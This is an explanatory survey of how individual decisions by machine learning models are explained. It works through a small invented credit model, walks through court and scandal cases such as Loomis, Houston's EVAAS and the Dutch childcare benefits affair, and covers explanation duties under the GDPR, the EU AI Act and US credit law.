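# Explaining individual decisions made with machine learning models: a survey for practitioners

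## What an individual explanation is

An individual explanation, also called a local explanation, is an account of why a statistical model gave its output for one particular case, such as why a bank's model put an applicant's risk of default at 42%, or why a hospital's model placed a patient in the high-risk group. Interest in these explanations grew as banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices began using machine learning for consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person that affect credit, work, health, liberty, benefits or similar interests. European data protection law and American credit law both require firms to give some account of such decisions. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns. The reviewer is the official, analyst or clinician who sees the model's output and then decides or advises. These two may want quite different things, and much of the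 confusion in the field comes from using the word "explanation" for all of them.

### From past cases to a cut-off

Older decision software followed rules that people wrote. In machine learning, a pattern-recognition algorithm instead works through a large set of examples and extracts relationships that might serve as a basis for decisions (Selbst and Barocas, 2018, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*). For a lender, the examples are past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower, which are the model's inputs, and the outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted.

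Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predicted probabilities fit those outcomes as well as possible. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) sets out the usual measure of fit, the log-loss. If the model gave a loan a probability p of default, that loan adds −ln(p) to the loss when the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) when the borrower repaid. A default that the model had put at 2% adds 3.9 to the loss, and one that it had put at 60% adds only 0.5, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. People still choose what to predict and which records to use, but they no longer write the rule.

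The model outputs a predicted risk, which leads to a decision only once someone sets a cut-off and the lender refuses everyone whose risk reaches it. The cut-off is a policy choice. If the lender raises it from 25% to 40%, it will accept people it previously refused, even though the model and the data are the same. Explaining a refusal is therefore slightly different from explaining a score.

### A credit model small enough to check

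Take an invented lender whose model predicts the risk of default, in percent, from three yes-or-no facts:

risk = 5 + 10M + 8D + 4L + 15MD

M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, D is 1 if she has high debt, and L is 1 if she has been in her job only a short time; otherwise each is 0. The lender refuses anyone with a risk of 25 or more. All three are 1 for this applicant, so her risk is 5 + 10 + 8 + 4 + 15 = 42, and the lender refuses her.

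The last term, 15MD, counts only when a missed payment and high debt occur together. It is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of two or more inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Among all applicants 20% have missed a payment, 30% have high debt, 40% have short job tenure, and 15% have both a missed payment and high debt. Job tenure is independent of the other two. That is enough to fill in the whole population:

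| Facts on file | Predicted risk (%) | Share of applicants (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 39 | accept |
| L | 9 | 26 | accept |
| D | 13 | 9 | accept |
| M | 15 | 3 | accept |
| D and L | 17 | 6 | accept |
| M and L | 19 | 2 | accept |
| M and D | 38 | 9 | refuse |
| M, D and L | 42 | 6 | refuse |

The average predicted risk is 13.25%. Missed payments and high debt tend to go together. Three quarters of the applicants who have missed a payment also have high debt, and if the two were unrelated, only 6% of all applicants would have both. Such overlaps are common in real data and cause problems for several explanation methods.

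This formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough in form for a person to work through its calculation by hand. Here we use it to test an explanation method. The method explains the refusal without access to the formula, and we then compare its explanation with the formula itself.

### Why boosted trees and neural networks are hard to read

Boosted decision trees are harder to explain. A single decision tree is a chain of tests (has she missed a payment? is her debt above some amount?) that ends in a predicted value, and a small one is easy to read. Boosting fits many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their outputs to make a prediction. Each tree may test several inputs, and the same input appears in many trees with different thresholds, so, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, it is hard to gauge what any one input contributes.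 *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that a lender whose predictions come from hundreds of trees has no scorecard-style table of coefficients to give a regulator.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers instead of applying tests to them. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a nonlinear function to the sums. A large network has many weights, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

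Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can practically inspect them. A model is easier to grasp, they argue, if its output changes at a steady rate with each input, always moves in the same direction, makes no sudden jumps, and depends on few inputs. The small credit model is fairly easy to grasp by these criteria, since it considers only three adverse facts and each one always raises the risk. Even so, the effect of high debt depends on whether the applicant has missed a payment. It raises her risk by 8 points if she has not and by 23 if she has. A person cannot keep track of such dependencies in a model with two hundred inputs and interactions among many of them.

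The test for transparency is whether a person could run the model in her head, which the literature calls simulatability. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that a model made of a very large number of simple rules also fails this test. The same survey treats the line between transparent and opaque models as a convention, with degrees in between, which seems right. A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. The applicant can no more read a secret three-line formula than a neural network, though the remedy is different.

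### Three distinctions that sort the methods

Explanations may be local or global. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines global interpretability as people being able to follow the whole logic of a model to all its possible outcomes, and local interpretability as their being able to understand only the reasons for a specific decision. The two kinds of explanation can emphasize different factors. In an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a credit model puts half its weight on income overall, but credit history was the deciding factor for one applicant. If the bank sends her the overall weights, the information is true but does not explain why she was refused.

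A second distinction is where the explanation comes from. If a model is interpretable by design, the explanation is the calculation itself. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds that researchers usually accept as readable. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method run after training. It can have errors of its own, so unlike the first kind, it may lack faithfulness, which means that it may not match what the model does.

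Post hoc methods differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model and could suit an outside auditor who can query a model but not open it. A model-specific method uses the internals of a particular type of model, such as the weights of a linear model or the thresholds in a tree. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, point out that an analyst can use the same agnostic method to compare two rival models. They also note that such a method can be slow when the model is complex or has many inputs, and that its explanations vary with the sample of cases the analyst supplies.

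### The field as it stood in 2021

"Explaining individual decisions made with machine learning models: a survey for practitioners" gives a convenient overview of the subject at the time. The group that wrote it also published a case study on estimating poverty. For the survey, they searched literature mostly from 2010 to 2020, chose papers for their conceptual contribution and number of citations, and included only methods that can explain a single prediction. Their table lists 26 such methods.

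The survey divides model-agnostic methods into two groups. Perturbation methods alter the inputs of a case, collect the model's outputs for these synthetic inputs, and use them to work out how much each input matters. Contrastive methods compare the case with others, either similar cases with the same outcome or close ones with a different outcome. The table lists eleven perturbation methods and three contrastive methods. It classifies the search for a minimal change that flips the outcome as contrastive, but the text describes it among the perturbation methods.

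The other twelve are model-specific. One was built for trees and eleven for neural networks, including five for images. Yet Carrillo and colleagues observed that tree-based models had lately been outperforming neural networks in socially relevant applications, and they expected research to shift toward tree-based models.

The categories remain more current than the list. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) still sorts methods as post hoc or interpretable, local or global, and model-specific or model-agnostic. Each category has become more detailed, however. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers only methods that split one prediction into a sum over the inputs, yet it divides them into four families and includes a table of the mathematical axioms that each satisfies.

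### Four questions an explanation may answer

All of these schemes sort methods by how they work. Someone who has just had a loan refused starts from what she wants to know. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, came closer to her position when they reviewed technical and legal proposals and boiled them down to a few styles of explanation that a firm might plausibly send to a customer. Three of their styles correspond to the first three questions below. (Their remaining style gave outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.)

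**Which inputs moved the score?** Attributions are numbers that give each input's share in the prediction. In one of the loan scenarios that Binns and colleagues showed to participants, existing debts had an attribution of minus 7. Computing attributions for the applicant with a risk of 42 requires two choices. The first is the reference case or group to compare her with, which could be an applicant with nothing on file, at 5, or the average applicant, at 13.25. The second is how to assign the 15 points that the missed payment and the debt produce only together. The formula does not determine either choice, and methods differ because these choices differ.

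**What would have changed the outcome?** A counterfactual explanation answers this by stating which changed inputs would have led to acceptance. A participant in the same study approved of a refusal that came with a statement that £2,000 more income, or a smaller loan, would have been enough. Such an explanation can be correct without showing how much weight each input had. It also doesn't always provide recourse, a course of action by which the decision subject can obtain a better outcome. Górski gives the example of age, which an applicant cannot reduce, though she may be able to cancel her credit cards.

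**Which past cases resemble this one?** Binns and colleagues invented a driver, Sarah, whom an insurer's model denied the cheapest premium. The insurer explained the decision by pointing to Claire, a former customer of nearly the same age, experience and mileage who had an accident the following year. This kind of explanation is appealing because people often reason from precedent. But *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* notes that such an example does not show which features of the earlier case counted. With more than a handful of inputs, no past customer matches exactly, so the choice of example depends on how similarity is defined.

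**Was the decision justified?** Even an exact description of the model isn't enough to answer this. An applicant could have the formula and perfect answers to the first three questions, and still not know whether the missed payment on her file is hers, whether the lender has good grounds for counting short job tenure against anyone, whether the predictions are accurate for people like her, or why the cutoff is 25 rather than 40.

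Selbst and Barocas explain why people so often overlook the gap between describing a model's rule and justifying it. When readers see that a model counts missed payments, most supply the justification themselves because the link to default makes sense to them. But people value machine learning for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition doesn't supply a justification for those. Selbst and Barocas cite the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. That rule is clear, but nobody can say whether it is sensible. They call this property nonintuitiveness and distinguish it from inscrutability, because simplifying the model does not fix it. They propose examining how the model was built, using records of the options the developers considered and the constraints they faced.

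Górski makes a similar point from legal theory. People expect a judge to explain a decision with facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not with the pattern of neurons that fired while she was deciding. Górski thinks much technical explanation is like that pattern of neurons. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on AI in the public sector, found that "explainability" covered both kinds of expectation. Some of what participants wanted to know concerned the technical workings, and some concerned the norms behind a decision, including who was in charge and whom to contact. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) also distinguishes how a decision arose from why it holds, and adds that people can contest a rule, an input or an authority only if it was recorded.

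In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) apply justification to the use of the model as a whole, which means asking whether it is reliable, whether it is fair, and whether it predicts the right thing. One of their examples is a health model that predicts the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. That model would be predicting the wrong thing even if the explanations of its individual scores were flawless. They argue that experts have to establish such matters, and that developers and the institutions that decide bear the burden of showing reliability. They distinguish justification from recourse, which concerns a future decision, and from contesting, in which the decision subject seeks to have a past decision revoked and has to find the error herself. They also acknowledge an opposing view, that justifying an algorithmic decision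 requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. The applicant has some cause to favor this view, since a model that is reliable on average may still have refused her because of somebody else's missed payment.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) examines how far explanations can help the loan applicant overturn her refusal, and ranks the possible grounds by strength. The strongest is that the decision was wrong because she would have repaid. The second is that the facts on file didn't warrant the decision. Two weaker grounds follow, the stronger of which is that the model makes mistakes somewhere among cases similar to hers. The paper concludes that explanations, even combined with human intuition, can support only these two weaker grounds. The first two grounds need evidence from outside the model, for instance that another model, just as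 accurate on past loans, would have accepted her.

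## Why governments and firms hesitate to adopt opaque models

Carrillo and colleagues observed that many governments and companies are reluctant to adopt sophisticated models because the output is hard to explain. An agency may fear errors that its staff cannot find, decisions that people cannot contest, or discrimination that nobody notices. A firm may be liable for a decision it cannot account for. Its staff may ignore the model's scores, or the supplier may refuse to disclose how the model works. Explanation methods help with some of these problems but do little for others, depending largely on whether the problem comes from the model's complexity, from secrecy, or from the policy the model serves.

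### Errors that staff cannot find

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience of more than a hundred government and non-profit projects. Their running example is a system that police departments use to identify officers at risk of an adverse incident, such as an unjustified use of force, so that the department can offer counselling or change the officer's duties. Investigators often decide whether an incident was unjustified long after it happened. If developers train the model on the complete record, its inputs will include that later verdict. This error, called data leakage, can make a model perform very well in testing and then fail on live cases, where no verdict exists yet. A list of the most influential inputs could expose the error, because a field recording the state of the investigation would appear near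 the top.

This is a problem of complexity, and explanation methods suit it well because the developers own the model, can query it as often as they like, and know enough to recognize an input that should not be there. The people in the three cases below had fewer of these advantages.

### Houston: teachers' scores that nobody could check

In 2011 the Houston school district licensed a system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. According to Courthouse News, it rates teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The district used the scores when deciding which teachers to dismiss and which to give bonuses. The local teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014, arguing that the district was depriving teachers of their jobs without due process.

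In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed that claim to proceed to trial but rejected the argument that using the scores was irrational. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. A data-entry mistake or a bug in the code could have made a score wrong without the teacher being able to find out. Even a known error was hard to correct, because the scores depended on one another and changing one meant rerunning the analysis for everyone.

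The parties settled that October. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) instead described the settlement as an agreement to stop using the system.

Secrecy caused most of the harm here. The calculation was complicated, but a statistician with the equations and the data could have repeated it. Attributions would have been a poor substitute for that access. They might have shown a teacher which pupils' results lowered her score, but not whether SAS had the right results on file or had computed the score correctly. Smith concluded that a court should strike down the policy of dismissing people based on secret scores, and could leave the trade secrets alone.

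### Loomis: a secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a risk score that Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighted the inputs. He also objected to the score's use of gender.

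The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and his criminal record, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it also held that a judge may not treat the score as decisive, and that the report must warn that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

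The obstacle was again secrecy. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the violent-reoffending score as a weighted sum of a few items, which a person could follow if she had the weights. With the company's cooperation, an explanation method could have shown Loomis how much each item contributed. That would have made the score easier to contest, but it would not have addressed his larger complaint that a court should sentence him as an individual and not by the record of a group he resembles. That is a policy question, and a fully public formula would raise it too.

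### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff examined those with the highest risk scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who examined the flagged applications received no information about why the model had scored them as it did. The applicants did not know the reasons either.

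An attribution for each flagged case could have helped by showing citizenship among the reasons, although a list of the model's inputs would have exposed the same problem with less work. Attributions are less reliable for detecting subtler discrimination. If the developers had removed citizenship, correlated inputs could have taken over part of its effect and would have appeared in the explanation instead.

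Bad policy caused most of the harm. The tax administration demanded repayment of a full year's benefit for small faults such as a missing signature, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, without needing the model to select them. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Even a perfect explanation of the risk score would only have told a mother why an official had opened her file, and would not have reduced the amount she had to repay.

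### What firms report about their own systems

The newest official figures on firms come from the fourth survey of AI in UK finance, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, published in October 2026. Of the 196 respondents, 86% use AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. Outside systems now make up 39% of all the systems firms reported and 53% of those they consider most important.

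Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) lists limited transparency among the prominent constraints on adoption. It also reports that 81% of firms rely on vendors' assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems. The detailed results describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey. More than half of the reported systems are generative AI, so the figures cover chatbots and coding assistants at least as much as credit models.

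The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood their systems, while 34% claimed complete understanding. Firms attributed their partial understanding largely to third-party models. Most firms found explainability a hindrance, but few treated it as the main obstacle. Transparency and explainability were a large constraint on adoption for 16%, a medium one for 38% and a small one for 25%, while a shortage of skilled staff was a large constraint for 25%.

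In 2024, 81% of firms using AI employed at least one explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. A firm can apply such a method to a model it bought if the contract allows enough queries, but the firm cannot learn from the results which data the vendor trained the model on or what changed in the last update. Firms need contractual rights to that information, and Lewis Silkin notes that negotiations increasingly cover these rights.

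According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA holds firms accountable for customer outcomes whatever algorithm or vendor they use. A bank that buys an opaque credit model is therefore answerable for refusals whose basis it cannot inspect. Drawing on their experience in industry, Verma, Dickerson and colleagues doubt in *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* (2021) that this accountability has much effect on firms. They say firms want explanations for regulatory and reputational reasons, but vague rules and lax enforcement give them little incentive to invest. They think reputation matters more than legal pressure in the United States.

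Staff can also hold up a model that the leadership has approved. Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish the trust of policymakers who adopt a system from that of the social workers or health workers who act on its output. Both groups need explanations in terms they understand. A senior police officer can judge whether "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" is a sensible warning sign, but cannot make that judgment about a statistical composite of arrest data. The researchers caution that trust also depends on stable predictions, training, and whether users helped build the model. In banks, the reluctance often comes from the staff who check other departments' risks. The Bank of England held discussions with firms in late 2025, and RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) lists cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods among the things slowing deployment.

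IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries were willing to use a black-box model if it gave better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The question was hypothetical, however, and Microsoft and SAS, the supplier of Houston's system, took part in the research. Both sell AI products to banks. British firms were more cautious in their actual plans for AI agents. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to perform high-impact tasks such as approving customer outcomes.

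### Whether validation can take the place of explanation

Hesitating to adopt an opaque model can do harm. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a city where 5% of homes contain lead hazards, as do 30% of the homes a model flags. Inspectors who visit a hundred homes will find about five with hazards if they choose at random, and about thirty if they use the model. If the city rejects the model because nobody can explain it, inspectors will find 25 fewer hazardous homes, and children will go on living in them. The alternative to an opaque model is often an official or a doctor who cannot say accurately how she reached her judgment and who may produce reasons for it afterwards.

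The philosopher Alex John London bases the best-known defence of opaque models, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), on the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were justified because it was effective. Theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London therefore calls for careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable at a defined task, and for limiting its use to that task.

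In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also criticized the explanations themselves. A heat map laid over a chest X-ray marks the region that most affected the output, but doesn't show what in that region mattered. The clinician has to guess, and she may well assume that the model relied on the same sign of disease she would have looked for. Ghassemi et al. conclude that current methods cannot reassure anyone about a single patient's result, and recommend thorough validation across different populations. They still consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults in a model.

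That concession matters because validation can fail in ways that explanations help to reveal. A leaked input improves test results as well as training results, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will mistake it for an improvement. Outcomes are also harder to observe outside medicine. A hospital can often follow patients whatever the model predicted, but a lender does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. And institutions do not always validate a model before they start using it. Wisconsin's courts were using COMPAS without a completed study of its accuracy in their own state.

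The comparison with human judgment is fair but incomplete. A person's stated reasons may be inaccurate, but an appeal body can question her about them. Her mistakes also affect only her own cases, whereas a fault in a model recurs in every similar case. For years, however, human officials and a right of appeal failed to protect the Dutch parents.

In its 2026 review, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) criticized firms that concentrate on explaining how a model works but fail to show that customers do well. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also said in the review that it expects firms to ensure that decisions can be explained.

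London's argument is strongest where the institution and the person want the same result and can see whether they got it, as with a doctor and her patient. It is weaker for the applicant whom the small credit model refused. Suppose the lender has validated that model and its predictions are exactly right on average. The people it refuses have an average risk of 39.6%, so about 60 of every 100 would have repaid, but validation cannot identify which ones. Validation also would not reveal that a missed payment on the applicant's record was really somebody else's. Without that missed payment, her risk would be 17% and the lender would have accepted her. If the refusal letter names the missed payment as a main reason, she can check whether it is hers.

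## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A lender's duty to tell the applicant about the missed payment depends on where she lives and how the lender reached its decision. In the United States, the law entitles her to specific reasons for a refusal of credit, even if a loan officer decided without a model. In the European Union, data protection law gives her a right to an explanation if the decision was automated. A newer EU law on AI adds a similar right for decisions people make with a model's help, although that right may have little effect before December 2027.

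### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Two provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect her to a similar degree. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on the contract or her consent, she has at least the right to give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and an account of the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

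A firm could try to avoid these duties by separating scoring from decision-making. The German credit bureau SCHUFA calculates scores and leaves the lending decisions to its customers. After one customer refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights, which it treated as trade secrets, and pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

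The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The German court had found that banks refused credit in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain anything, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not have the information. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

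The small credit model clearly falls under Article 22 if the lender automatically refuses everyone with a risk of 25 or more. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies if a loan officer looks at each score. If she nearly always follows the score, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the score is still the decision. If she often departs from it for reasons of her own, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant's claim to an explanation is much weaker.

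### What the Court of Justice found insufficient, and what could suffice

For years lawyers disputed whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The CJEU settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the right exists.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency later told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges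 of data that receive the same value. He also wanted the agency to produce a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU started instead from the purpose of the explanation. A person cannot effectively contest a decision, or express her view of it, unless she understands the reasons for it. She is therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The firm cannot excuse itself by saying the calculation is too complicated to explain. The judgment requires that she be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand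 how the firm used them, but the release is not binding.

The word "actually" matters for post hoc methods. The CJEU held that if the agency's equal weighting had produced one result and its real profiling another, the agency would have to explain the difference. By the same logic, a clear and plausible explanation would not satisfy Article 15 if it misdescribed the model. Faithfulness is a legal concern as well as a technical one, but the CJEU gave no test for measuring it.

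The court's one concrete suggestion was that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with a risk of 42 would learn that her risk would have been 17 without the missed payment and 19 without the high debt. Either change would have led to acceptance. With longer job tenure, her risk would have been 38, and the lender would still have refused her.

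Following this suggestion may not satisfy the law, because the CJEU wrote "could" and left the finding to the national court. A lender that told the applicant only about the debt would be telling her truthfully how the result could have changed, but she would not learn that the missed payment had counted against her. It would then be hard to argue that she understood which of her data the lender had used.

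If the lender counted somebody else's missed payment against the applicant, she also needs a right to check the data, which the CJEU treated as separate from understanding the logic. The opening words of Article 15(1) of the GDPR entitle her to the personal data themselves. The copy of her file would show which missed payment the lender had counted, and Article 16 lets her have mistakes corrected.

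### Trade secrets under the GDPR

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the competing interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see, but it cannot withhold everything.

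This is a better position than Loomis or the Houston teachers had, because their suppliers could keep their methods from everyone outside the company. But if the authority decides that the person may see only part of the information, she has to rely on its staff to notice a wrong weight or an error in the code, and they may have neither the time nor the expertise. The process can also be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what it had to tell her.

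### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more useful where a person decides with the help of a model. Article 86 applies to decisions that a deployer (the organization using the system) bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

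Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems for recruitment, creditworthiness, pricing of life and health insurance, education, and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the supplier does not have to answer requests from affected people and only has to give the deployer the information needed to answer them, through the instructions for use.

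Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a decision by an official who reads a risk score and then opens a file. It also requires an explanation of more than the model. An attribution for each input might describe the score well, but it would not show whether the official looked at anything else or had the power to disregard the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably be used mainly in cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

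On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear when it takes effect in practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did so by moving the start of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every provision it does not list separately, and it does not list Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

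Two other provisions remove most of Article 86's effect for now. Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so a deployer can argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Article 111(2) is the stronger obstacle. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Every credit model now in use is such a system. A private lender that doesn't significantly change its model's design might therefore never come under Article 86, while providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

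Article 111(2) refers to the whole Regulation, except the prohibited practices, so an applicant would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027. The opposite reading has some support, because the legislators listed exactly what they were postponing and could have included Article 86. Her rights under the GDPR are the same on either reading, because the Omnibus did not change them.

### Specific reasons under American credit law

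American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, before machine learning was common in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them.

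The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. Citing the lender's internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually comply by using reason codes, which are short standard phrases that each state one main reason. The phrases "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment" from the regulation's sample form fit the small credit model well.

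The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that used a scoring system must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of employment" as a reason without stating what length would have been sufficient.

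An American notice can therefore be lawful and still give the applicant less information than the statement the CJEU suggested. The lender does not have to state which change would have led to acceptance. If it lists job tenure as a third reason, she may wait a year, apply again and be rejected again, with her risk having fallen only from 42 to 38.

Two CFPB circulars explained what these duties meant for machine learning. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender could not use its model's complexity to excuse vague reasons, and warned that a lender using post hoc explanations had to be able to validate their accuracy. Circular 2023-03 told lenders not to choose the closest phrase on the sample form when it did not reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, but Regulation B stayed in place. Its text already requires accurate reasons and does not allow a lender to choose the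 closest phrase on the form if that was not the factor used. The withdrawal mainly removed the explicit warning about validating post hoc methods.

The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 removed liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without any intent to discriminate. The proposal for the rule also covered discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but not the notice requirements in section 1002.9. The duty to give specific reasons is also in the Act itself, which the CFPB cannot repeal.

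### Which applicants to compare her with

To select the principal reasons, a lender has to decide what to compare the applicant's record with. Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for acceptance. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

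In the small credit model a higher score is worse, so the lender measures how far her points exceed the group's average. Nobody scores exactly at the cut-off. The closest accepted applicants are those with a missed payment and short job tenure, who score 19, and those with high debt and short job tenure, who score 17. The lender has to decide whether "slightly" covers both groups or only the first.

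| Term in the formula | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those accepted at 17 or 19 | Compared with those accepted at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| High debt | 5.6 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Short job tenure | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment and high debt together | 12.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 28.75 | 24.5 | 23 |

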